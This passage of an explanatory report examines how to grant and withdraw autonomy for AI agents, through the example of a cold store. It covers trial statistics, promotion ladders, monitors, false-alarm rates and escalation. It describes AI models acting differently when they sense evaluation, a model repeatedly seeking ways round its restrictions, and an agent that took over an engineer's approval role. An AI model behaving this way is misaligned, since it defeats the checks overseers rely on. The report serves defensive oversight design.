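The 2018 rules required companies to report any collision during testing within ten days and to list their disengagements once a year. Disengagements are times when the driver took over or the system gave up control. Counting them was a poor measure of safety, because a cautious company whose drivers took over early looked worse than a reckless one. The 2025 draft replaced the count with more frequent reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that stopped and blocked the road.

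In 2021, the DMV gave the General Motors subsidiary Cruise a permit to deploy driverless cars, but only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. The night hours suited the cars because the streets were emptier.

Regulators later let Cruise operate for longer hours, then restricted it in two steps. In August 2023, after a crash with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging from the DMV, but in 2024 it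 admitted that its report to a federal regulator had omitted the dragging.

The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with drivers, so the company returned to the first stage and could rebuild its record. The accident also shows that fallback states can be dangerous. Pulling over is usually the right response after a collision, but here it made the injuries worse because the car had misjudged what had happened.

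### What the permission covers

| Scheme | What allows the next stage | What the permission covers | Who can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | 250 patients, then 1,000, and the state's judgement | One task and a list of drugs, within Utah | The state, at any time |
| Nolla | 100 patients, then 400, a pass mark and state approval | One task and eight drugs, within Utah | The state |
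| ChestLink | A local audit and a supervised period | A certified product, introduced hospital by hospital | The notified body, or national authorities if it is unsafe |
| California | The DMV's judgement, with minimum mileage in the 2025 draft | A company's cars on stated roads and in stated conditions | The DMV |

None of these schemes reduces supervision based on time alone, whereas the Great Lakes water policy calls for at least six months of demonstration. Counting cases makes sense for prescriptions because the state learns very little from a month with only ten patients. If equipment behaves differently in summer and winter, its owner could reasonably require both a minimum number of cases and a minimum trial period.

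None of the Utah, European and Californian arrangements ties permission permanently to one version of the software. Europe's arrangement for ChestLink comes closest, since the notified body must approve significant changes. In Utah, Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement, promises regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training. California requires fresh approval before a company widens the conditions in which its cars drive, but lets it improve the software within those conditions. The European arrangement would suit an AI agent best, because the agent's underlying model can change after approval.

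### Taking the stages into a plant

Utah's second stage works only if review comes before most of the harm. A doctor who finds a bad renewal within a few days can call the patient, who may have taken only a few tablets. A radiologist can reread an X-ray a week later, though a missed tumour will have grown a little. A pharmacist also handles each renewal before the patient gets it, sees that an AI issued it and can send it back to a doctor. When an agent controls a compressor at 3 a.m., no one checks its commands before they take effect.

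The refrigerated store could therefore use the Utah stages for emails and orders, but for the cooling, the second stage would have to be a demonstration period with a qualified person in the building. Reviewing a sample of the agent's compressor decisions the next day could still reveal recurring mistakes.

The number of cases is also harder to reach. If one night counts as one case, matching the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages would take nearly three and a half years. Counting each of 100 decisions a night would shorten that to 13 nights, but those decisions would share the same weather, stock and machinery, so they would provide much less evidence than 1,250 separate patients.

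The owner could cheaply and easily copy part of ChestLink's retrospective audit by giving the agent last year's temperature records and asking what it would have done at each moment. In ChestLink's audit, every answer can be checked because an X-ray stays the same whatever the software concludes. In the store, a different compressor setting at midnight would have changed every later reading, and the old records can't show what those readings would have been. The audit could therefore catch an obviously bad first move, but the owner would need a simulator or a supervised trial to test the rest.

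California's conditions are the easiest part to adopt. An owner could allow unattended running only below a certain outdoor temperature, with both compressors working and no delivery due, and widen those limits one at a time. Most workplaces have no one like the DMV to decide. The store's owner saves the night wages and also judges whether the trial went well. It would help to have someone who doesn't share in the savings judge the trial instead, and to let the permission expire after a year unless that person renews it.

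## How much does a clean trial prove, and when should autonomy be taken back?

The Great Lakes water policy calls for six months of supervised running, while Utah measures the supervised period in patients. Several proposals from 2026 would let an AI agent earn authority through its record at work. They cover who decides and what to measure, but only one, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, says how long that record should be, and it sets the length at 50 actions. Statistics can suggest a better figure, but it is large enough to be inconvenient. Even six months without a failure is not enough to confidently rule out a failure rate of about six a year.

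### Promotion by correction rate

The most detailed rules come from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their agent holds a separate level of authority for each skill, so the refrigerated store could trust it with defrosts while still checking all its emails to suppliers. There are four levels:

1. The agent only observes people at work.
2. It writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one before it takes effect.
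3. It prepares actions for execution, and a person approves each one first.
4. It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

A person can move the agent from observing to drafting after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, measured over a window of consecutive outputs:

correction rate = outputs that a human corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

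If staff corrected 4 of the last 200 defrost decisions, the correction rate is 2%. For the agent to be promoted, this rate must be at or below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the system has an automatic quality scorer, a set share of the outputs must also reach an acceptable score. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the system records who did so.

The system automatically lowers the agent's level for a skill if the correction rate rises above a second threshold, or if the agent becomes too uncertain because its inputs are unlike those it has seen before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation.

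Weber and Taneja give no values for the thresholds or the size of the window. Taken literally, their requirement for improvement would also block the promotion of an agent that never needed a correction, because its rate could not fall below zero. An owner could easily fix this by waiving the requirement for agents with very low rates, but a real trial would probably have exposed the problem.

Weber and Taneja, who both work for the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on how a particular professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and switching to a different way of generating answers restored it. The pilot measured the quality of written answers and did not test whether the promotion and demotion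 rules take effect at the right time.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. This works in the daytime, but at night there is no reviewer to check. Unseen errors count as outputs that needed no correction, so the correction rate would fall as soon as the agent started working alone. It couldn't trigger a demotion until someone reviewed the night's work. The store would need a trigger that doesn't rely on human corrections, such as a separate thermometer.

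### A vendor's tiers and Singapore's guidance

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme that customers can build with Amazon's cloud services. Each agent has a score from 0 to 100 that determines its tier.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
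| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. Its score covers its last 50 actions, with accuracy counting for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. To be promoted, an agent must stay at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for all 50 actions. It drops a tier when its score falls to the bottom of its current tier. The five-point gap stops it from moving up and down repeatedly.

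Safety also has its own minimum score, and an agent that falls below it is demoted immediately. Without this rule, an agent with full marks on everything else could stay in the top tier with a safety score of 55. Software outside the agent enforces each tier by blocking forbidden actions, so the limits don't depend on the agent remembering them.

The food store's agent makes about 100 decisions a night, so a window of 50 covers half a night. In principle, an agent that started at 22:00 could qualify for its first promotion by about 02:00. AWS offers its figures as a starting template, and they may suit an agent that handles hundreds of refunds a day, but they would be far too low for a cold store. The whole agent also gets a single score, so good work on emails could make up for poor work on the compressors. Weber and Taneja's separate levels would prevent this.

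Earned autonomy has wide support among experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It also recommends reassessing approval while an agent operates, because an agent that keeps memories and receives new inputs may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. The report acknowledges that governance lags behind the way organisations already grant autonomy.

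The Singapore government's own guidance is more practical. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, but sets no minimum period or pass mark for doing so. They can start with experienced users, a few trusted tools, or lower-risk systems. The store's owner could begin with a single cold room full of cheap goods and let the agent schedule only the defrosts. The framework also advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible or unusual actions and to keep testing agents after deployment. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), a revision in May drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency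 to trust a machine too much, among the subjects of the revision's new advice and case studies.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages of autonomy and makes each advance depend on demonstrated reliability. This proposal is also untested, since its customer-service agent is only an illustration. AWS reports no results from a working deployment either.

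*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) objects to promotion ladders in general. It argues that good performance can justify more freedom below a fixed ceiling but should never raise the ceiling. Even below the ceiling, a good record may support a decision about reliability, but a claim that the agent is secure also needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit or a test the agent can't run on itself. At the store, the ceiling could rule out any change to the alarm thresholds. A thousand good nights of defrosting wouldn't justify lifting that ban, because they provide no evidence about how the agent would treat the alarms.

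### What 180 clean nights can show

Before the trial starts, the store's owner has to decide what counts as a failure. A reasonable definition is any night when food gets too warm, the agent breaks an operating limit, or the agent doesn't phone when it should. Suppose the agent then runs the store for 180 nights, with qualified staff on duty, and has no failures.

Let p be the chance of a failure on any one night. If the nights are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of n clean nights is

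(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for a long trial,

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 180 nights the bound is 3/180, or about 1.7% a night, which is about six failures a year. The agent may be much better than that, but the trial alone can't show it.

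The same formula gives the chance that agents of different quality would pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of 180 clean nights |
| --- | --- |
| Once a month | 0.2% |
| Six times a year | 5% |
| Four times a year | 14% |
| Twice a year | 37% |
| Once a year | 61% |
| Once in five years | 91% |

The trial is therefore good at catching an agent that fails every month, and a store would be foolish to skip it, but it can't reliably distinguish an agent that fails twice a year from one that fails once in five years. That difference matters a great deal to a store that can lose all its stock in one night.

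To bound the rate at one failure a year, the owner would need about 3 × 365 = 1,095 clean nights, or three years of paying for both the agent and the night shift. One failure during the trial would raise that to about 1,730 nights. Few owners would wait that long, and the agent's vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

An owner can also get a clean trial by repeating the trial enough times. An agent that fails four times a year has a 14% chance of passing any one trial. If the owner starts again after each failure and allows up to five attempts, the agent has about a 52% chance of passing one. The owner should fix the number of attempts in advance or count every night since the first attempt began. The same problem arises if an owner tests five agents and keeps whichever has a clean record.

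A company with ten similar stores could collect 1,095 nights in under four months. Combining nights this way helps most with faults that strike each store separately, such as a blocked drain. It helps less with a fault in the shared software, which could appear in all ten stores on the same night. A four-month trial also leaves out most of the year.

### Nights that are not alike

The calculation assumes that the nights in the trial resemble those that follow, but a store's nights may not. Suppose the agent fails only on the year's twenty hottest nights, with a one-in-twenty chance on each, so it averages one failure a year. If the trial runs from October to March, the agent is certain to pass, and the owner learns nothing about the problem from the 180 nights. The owner could extend the trial through the summer, or allow unattended running only up to the highest outdoor temperature at which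 the agent has already worked.

Rare equipment faults cause a similar difficulty. If a compressor seizes once in five years, the chance of it seizing during the trial is only about 9%. Most trials would end without showing how the agent responds, and the clean record would mostly reflect the compressor's reliability.

If the agent writes a wrong defrost rule in its notes, it may also repeat the mistake every night until someone notices. Similarly, thirty successful nights may test the agent little more than one does if the weather is always mild and the stock stays the same.

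Software updates are a bigger problem, since the trial tested the old version. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that new tools or a new configuration can also change an agent. Weber and Taneja's system changes by design, because each human correction goes into a memory that can affect later outputs within hours. The agent may improve during a trial, but the early nights are then weaker evidence of how it performs by the end.

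If a vendor replaces the model every three months, no version can have more than about 90 nights behind it. Even with no failures, that gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.3% a night, or 12 failures a year. An owner who required a new six-month trial after every update could never leave the agent unattended. Freezing the model version would avoid this, but the owner would miss some improvements. Otherwise, the owner could match the new trial to the size of the change. A new model might need a full trial, while a small change to the instructions might need a few weeks and a repeat of every challenge test. AWS does part of this automatically by running a set of tests whenever someone changes an agent's instructions, configuration or tools. A single unauthorised action in a simulated attack blocks the new version.

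The store can change too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* notes that an agent's authority may become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same. If the owner starts storing vaccines where frozen peas used to be, the old failure rate may still be correct but would no longer be acceptable.

### Being watched

Qualified staff are on duty during a demonstration period but not during unattended operation. Some AI models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently because of it. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. They also report that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions.

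A longer trial can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent fails on average once a year when it sees signs that people are watching and once a month when it doesn't. It would have a 61% chance of passing a 180-night trial, then fail about twelve times in its first year unattended. The formula would be correct only for the agent's behavior under supervision.

The evidence for this behaviour comes from tests of models, none of which involved an agent running a plant. An agent scheduling defrosts may have no reason to behave differently when staff are present. But it could easily use a staff rota, door sensors or the speed of replies to its messages to work out whether they are. The owner can remove some of these clues by hiding the rota from the agent and using the same instructions and recording equipment before and after promotion. Bengio and colleagues also suggest reducing the cues that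 reveal an evaluation. After promotion, the owner could keep staff on duty on randomly chosen nights, without the agent being able to tell, and compare those nights with the rest.

Staff can affect the trial's result even if the agent ignores them. Someone who hears a cold-room door rattling will close it, and nobody will record a failure. The trial then measures the agent and the night staff together. To avoid this, staff could agree to step in only when the room reaches a set temperature, well before the food is at risk, and to write down each time they do. The owner should count those nights as ones when the agent needed help.

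### Getting more from the same trial

Challenge tests are the best way to learn how an agent handles rare faults without waiting for them. If staff cut the power to a compressor 60 times, under varied conditions, and the agent responds correctly each time, the same rule puts its chance of responding wrongly at no more than about 3/60, or 5%. If the real fault happens once in five years, the agent should mishandle it no more than about once a century. This assumes that the tests resemble the real fault, and it covers only the faults that someone thought to test. Cutting the power is a better test than feeding in a false signal, as the Coast Guard found with ships' alarms.

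The owner can also reduce the harm from each failure. Suppose a failed night spoils $20,000 of food. Six failures a year would cost $120,000, which is probably more than the night worker's wages. If an independent thermostat takes over when a room warms by two degrees and limits the loss to $500, the same six failures would cost $3,000. The owner could then accept an agent with a 180-night record and learn more about it during ordinary use. The thermostat can't limit the loss if the only compressor seizes, so the store would also need a spare compressor to protect against mechanical faults.

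Counting near misses as well as failures makes a trial more informative, because near misses happen more often. At the store, a near miss could be a night when a room warmed for an hour and then recovered. An agent that fails once a year has a 61% chance of getting through a 180-night trial without a failure. If there are ten near misses for every failure, the same agent would have about five near misses in that trial, and the chance of it having none is under 1%.

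The ten-to-one ratio is invented, and the real figure would depend on the store. Some failures, such as a wrongly cancelled repair, also come without warning. Near misses are most useful for problems that develop gradually and that an independent instrument can record.

AWS also keeps testing its agents at work by mixing planted cases with known right answers into their ordinary tasks. This could work well for the store's emails. It would be riskier for the cooling, because an agent given a false temperature reading might make a real change to the compressors. An owner could run the cooling tests while staff are in the building and the email tests at night.

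### Taking authority back

Weber and Taneja make demotion quicker than promotion, as does AWS. This makes sense because demoting a good agent by mistake costs only some night wages, while keeping a bad one could mean losing the stock.

One early failure is weaker evidence of an unreliable agent than it may seem, but it still justifies a demotion. An agent that fails once a year on average has about an 8% chance of failing in its first 30 nights unattended, compared with about 39% for one that fails six times a year. A failure in the first month should therefore make the owner more suspicious, although a fairly good agent could have been unlucky. Bringing the night staff back while someone finds the cause costs little compared with another spoiled room.

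Automatic demotion is mainly a problem at night, when nobody is there to take over. AWS's lowest tier lets an agent read information but not change anything. This is safe in an office, where work can wait until a person returns. But if the store's agent drops to that tier at 3 a.m., nobody can adjust the cooling. Weber and Taneja's third level has the same problem, since every action would wait for approval from someone who is asleep. Demotion during an unattended night therefore also has to trigger the fallback state, which hands the compressors back to the thermostat and timer.

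The owner can take back autonomy for some tasks and leave it in place for others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, while permissions for tasks such as running critical infrastructure would change with the risk. An agent that mishandled a compressor could keep drafting stock orders for the manager to read in the morning. But if the cause was something that affects its other tasks too, such as careless reading of instructions, the owner should take back control of more than the compressors.

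Demotion should also follow some events that involve no error, such as a new model version, a broken thermometer, or weather outside the range in the trial. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found in a study of incidents that permissions tend to outlast the conditions that justified them. In one case, an agent took over an engineer's permissions and place in an approval process, so a check that was meant to involve a second person went ahead without that person making the decision. An expiry date on the permission would force the owner to review it.

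People may be least inclined to check an automated system when its record is good. Computer Weekly quotes IMDA's warning about the tendency to "over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past". After a year of nights without incident, the owner may stop running challenge tests because they always pass. Automatic triggers help because they don't depend on anyone staying suspicious.

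### A pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which the company reduced a model's autonomy. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had released it to a limited group of its own staff under monitoring. It took unwanted actions that pre-release tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable, but together they led to something nobody would have approved.

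OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause the work and alert the user, and it gave users better tools for seeing what the model had done. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions that still got through to be of low severity and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

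The sequence is a sensible model for other organisations because OpenAI kept the first release small enough to stop and tested the repairs against the failures that had caused the pause. The evidence that the repairs worked is limited, since OpenAI assessed its own model and notes that recreating a situation doesn't always reproduce the behaviour. It also gives the length of the clean period in weeks but not the number of tasks, so an outsider can't calculate a bound on the failure rate.

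Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI wrote that both had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment.

The monitor would be weaker at the food store than in an office, because pausing the agent protects the stock only if something else takes over the cooling, and an alert helps only if the engineer wakes up. After a bad night, the owner could recreate the fault several times, with small variations and with staff in the building, before letting the agent control the compressors again. If the agent handles the fault properly, the owner could first give it back control of the defrosts, on a permission that expires after a month.

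## Who has to be woken, and can they act in time?

However good an agent's record is, a compressor will eventually fail on a night when the store is empty. Whether the food spoils then depends on the time between the fault and the repair, and people account for most of that time.

Suppose the owner has added a second standby engineer, so an unanswered call no longer ends the escalation chain. A compressor seizes, and the first engineer sleeps through the call.

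| Step | Minutes | Time since the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor detects that the compressor has stopped | 5 | 5 |
| The system calls the first engineer, who doesn't answer | 15 | 20 |
| It calls the second engineer, who acknowledges the call | 5 | 25 |
| The second engineer drives to the store | 40 | 65 |
| The engineer finds the fault | 30 | 95 |
| The engineer restores the cooling | 30 | 125 |

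The total is

5 + 15 + 5 + 40 + 30 + 30 = 125 minutes

The food lasts four hours, or 240 minutes, so typical response times leave 115 minutes to spare. If snow stretches the drive to 90 minutes and the repair also takes 90, the total is 235 minutes and the margin is five. An owner should plan with the slow figures, and can get them by timing real call-outs at night.

If the second engineer misses the call too, the later steps never start, and nobody comes until the morning staff arrive at 06:00. Driving, diagnosis and repair take 100 minutes in total, so if nobody answers within 140 minutes of the fault, it will probably be too late to save the food.

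Adding names to the call list helps less than it seems to, because calls can fail together. If two engineers each miss one call in ten and the misses are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred. But a storm that takes down the phone network blocks every call, and it may also have caused the fault.

The fallback state therefore has to start without waiting for anyone to answer. At the store, it could be a spare compressor that switches on when the main one stops, while the phone is still ringing. If the spare needed an engineer's approval, it would stay off whenever no engineer answered. The call is still necessary because the store has no other backup once the spare is running.

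### Who decides to call

The five minutes for detection are based on a sensor triggering the call. A sensor alarm sounds regardless of what the agent concludes, as in a ship's engine room. When the agent has to escalate, it must first recognise a problem and then decide to interrupt someone. This is the only option for problems that no sensor measures, such as a supplier's email withdrawing a batch of refrigerant. But anything that could ruin the stock before morning should have its own sensor wherever possible.

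Test results give good reasons not to rely on the agent's choice. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated human for them. When four leading models had all the information from the start, they solved 86–91% of the database tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. When they had to work out what to ask, the best model solved 39% of the database tasks and the worst 5%, and the best result on the programming tasks was about one in ten.

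The gaps usually appeared only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had just the task description. So an owner can't solve the problem by having the agent ask all its questions at 22:00, before the engineer goes to bed.

These results probably exaggerate the everyday risk, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. They also trained a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on.

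An agent may also behave less cautiously than its answers suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios involving matters such as files, calendars and purchases. Each model first judged a proposed action, then faced the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model chose to ask less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging the actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't explain the drop. Still, an agent's answer to "would you phone me about this?" is weak evidence of whether it would.

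Written rules worked far better. When a policy stated exactly when to act and when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested this way were right at least 97% of the time. "Phone before you take a compressor out of service" is therefore a better instruction than "phone if you are worried". However, the scenarios were synthetic, and a written rule helps only in situations its author thought of.

The wording of the call also matters, since the person answering may be half asleep. Pochampally replied to the agents' questions with a fixed message of approval. The agents went ahead 97.5% of the time after simple requests for permission, but only a third of the time after questions about timing, presumably because the approval didn't include a time. A night call should ask for one decision that the person can make with a one-word answer.

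Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. A choice between two reasonable approaches is a poor reason to wake someone, though a user already at the keyboard may welcome it.

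*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for escalation. The agent should escalate if

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the budget

where p is the estimated chance of success and τ is a threshold the owner sets. Software outside the agent can check the budget and hold a list of irreversible actions. The estimate p is harder to trust if it comes from the agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies agents that pass hard tasks to a stronger model when their own confidence drops, and its simulations show the method failing when that confidence is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Whether today's language models are calibrated well enough is still an open question.

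Ships have a similar rule for people. *Excerpts from the 2010 STCW Code*, part of the international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the engineer on watch to notify the chief engineer without delay in any emergency or "if in any doubt" about what to do. But the engineer must not hesitate to take immediate action for the safety of the ship. An agent should also do both, starting the spare compressor before it phones anyone.

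### Four false calls a night

The owner might not want to depend on the agent's judgement at all, and could add a monitor, a separate program that checks each action and phones the engineer if one looks harmful. The store's agent makes about 100 decisions a night, but a monitor that checks every command to every fan and valve might see 4,000 actions. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average night there are

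4,000 × 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.038 real calls

4,000 × 0.001 ≈ 4 false calls

and the share of calls that are real is

0.038 ÷ (0.038 + 4) ≈ 0.9%

The engineer gets about four false calls every night and a real one roughly every 26 nights. The monitor is accurate by most standards, but harmful actions are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false calls than real ones. An engineer who assumed that every call was false would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every real call.

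The table compares some ways of improving this.

| Arrangement | False calls | Share of calls that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor as above | Four a night | 0.9% |
| Monitor catches every harmful action | Four a night | 1% |
| Monitor checks only the 200 actions that could harm the stock | One every five nights | 16% |
| A second check dismisses 99% of false flags and 5% of real ones | One every 25 nights | 47% |

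Catching more harmful actions barely changes the share, because nearly all the calls come from harmless ones. Checking fewer actions helps much more, provided the owner has correctly identified the 200 that matter. Strict operating limits make this easier, since an action that the software blocks needs no monitor. The second check gives the best calculated result, but the calculation assumes that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors built on the same language model might well make the same mistakes, as the two agents at Anthropic's office shop did.

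### What can wait until morning

Sorting problems by severity spares the engineer some of the remaining calls. The Great Lakes water policy has major and minor alarms, and a store could use three classes. A stopped compressor or a warming room would start the fallback and wake the engineer, a flagged purchase would be held until 06:00, and a defrost that ran ten minutes long would only be logged. The owner should assign the classes in advance and prevent the agent from changing them, because it could otherwise avoid a call by downgrading a problem.

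With an automatic hold, the software blocks a doubtful action without phoning anyone. With the original monitor, the manager would find about four held actions each morning, nearly all of them harmless. That is acceptable for emails and orders, but equipment can't always wait. If the software holds a compressor command, something has to control the compressor in the meantime, and the thermostat is the obvious choice. The owner should also exempt any action that moves the store towards its fallback state. Otherwise, the monitor could flag the command to start the spare compressor and hold it until 06:00, and the food would spoil.

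Batching means collecting questions so that a person can answer them together. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which several agents share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks information can search old records or submit a question. It can keep working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The paper's method ranks questions by how much each would delay the other tasks. In simulations, it reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by 18–31% on average compared with three simpler rules. In a small trial with language-model agents, it helped most when the person was rarely available, as is usually the case at night.

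Their model also gives a rough guide to how long an agent should search before it calls. In the trial, there was a 30% chance that the records held the answer and an 80% chance that one search would find it if they did, so the first search had a 24% chance of success. After one failure, the next search had about a 6% chance, because the answer was then less likely to be in the records. A quick look at the maintenance records before a non-urgent call is reasonable, but a long search usually isn't. In an emergency, the agent should call at once and search while the phone rings.

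In the trial, notifying the person carried a smaller penalty than the time they spent answering. At night the notification is worse, because most of the harm comes from the phone waking the engineer, and withdrawing the question afterwards won't help them get back to sleep. The person in the model can also answer only one question at a time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often answer several in one session, which makes saving questions for a morning list more attractive than their results imply.

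*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. It is therefore worth measuring how much review an agent needs before buying the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

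### The hardest cases with the least practice

An engineer who answers a real call may still be unable to help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept people's skills in practice. So operators have to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong, and their skills have been fading since the automation arrived.

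Bainbridge also pointed out that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. As ice builds up on the store's cooling coils, the agent might run the compressor harder, keeping the room at the right temperature until the compressor reached its limit. The first call would come only then. An alarm on the compressor's workload, as well as on the room temperature, would give earlier warning.

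She noted that process plant operators often came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. and drives to the store hasn't had that preparation, so 30 minutes may not be enough for diagnosis.

She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to take over. The store could have its engineers run the cooling by hand for one day a month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends that people who oversee AI agents switch between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

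People also check automation less carefully once they trust it, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention. Experts were prone to it as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't cure it. Training and instructions also didn't reliably prevent automation bias, in which people miss a problem that the system hasn't reported or follow its wrong advice.

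Those findings come mostly from cockpit-style simulations and decision aids, but recent tests with AI agents suggest the same thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely.

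Better displays may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident but were not noticeably more accurate.

The system's name may even affect how well people check its work. The opinion piece *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. An owner who calls the agent "the night manager" could make the morning review slightly worse.

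None of these experiments tested someone who had just woken up. The standby engineer isn't monitoring anything, so complacency would most likely mean accepting the agent's explanation on the phone and going back to bed. During the call, the agent should give raw sensor readings and name a check that would show whether its explanation is wrong. For example, if the agent blames a faulty thermometer for a high room temperature reading, the engineer could ask for the reading from a second thermometer.

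### Rest after a broken night

When a standby engineer replaces the night shift, call-outs still take up some of that engineer's night. Under the seafarers' rules in *Excerpts from the 2010 STCW Code*, a seafarer who is on call for an unattended engine room must get "an adequate compensatory rest period" if call-outs disturb their normal rest. Watchkeepers must have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. They can normally split each day's rest into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long.

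Four false calls a night would make a mockery of the six-hour period. Spread evenly over eight hours, they leave no stretch of sleep longer than 96 minutes. If they come at random, the chance of a night with none is

e⁻⁴ ≈ 1.8%

or about one night in 55. If the monitor checked only the 200 actions that matter, about four nights in five would pass without a false call.

The code doesn't define "adequate" or make clear whether a call that the engineer resolves from bed counts as a call-out to work. It applies only to ships, and rules on land vary by country. But a store could adopt the principle by letting the engineer start late after a disturbed night and paying someone to cover the morning. If that happens often, the cover could cost nearly as much as the night shift did. The owner would then have a financial reason to reduce false calls, when otherwise most of the burden falls on the engineer.

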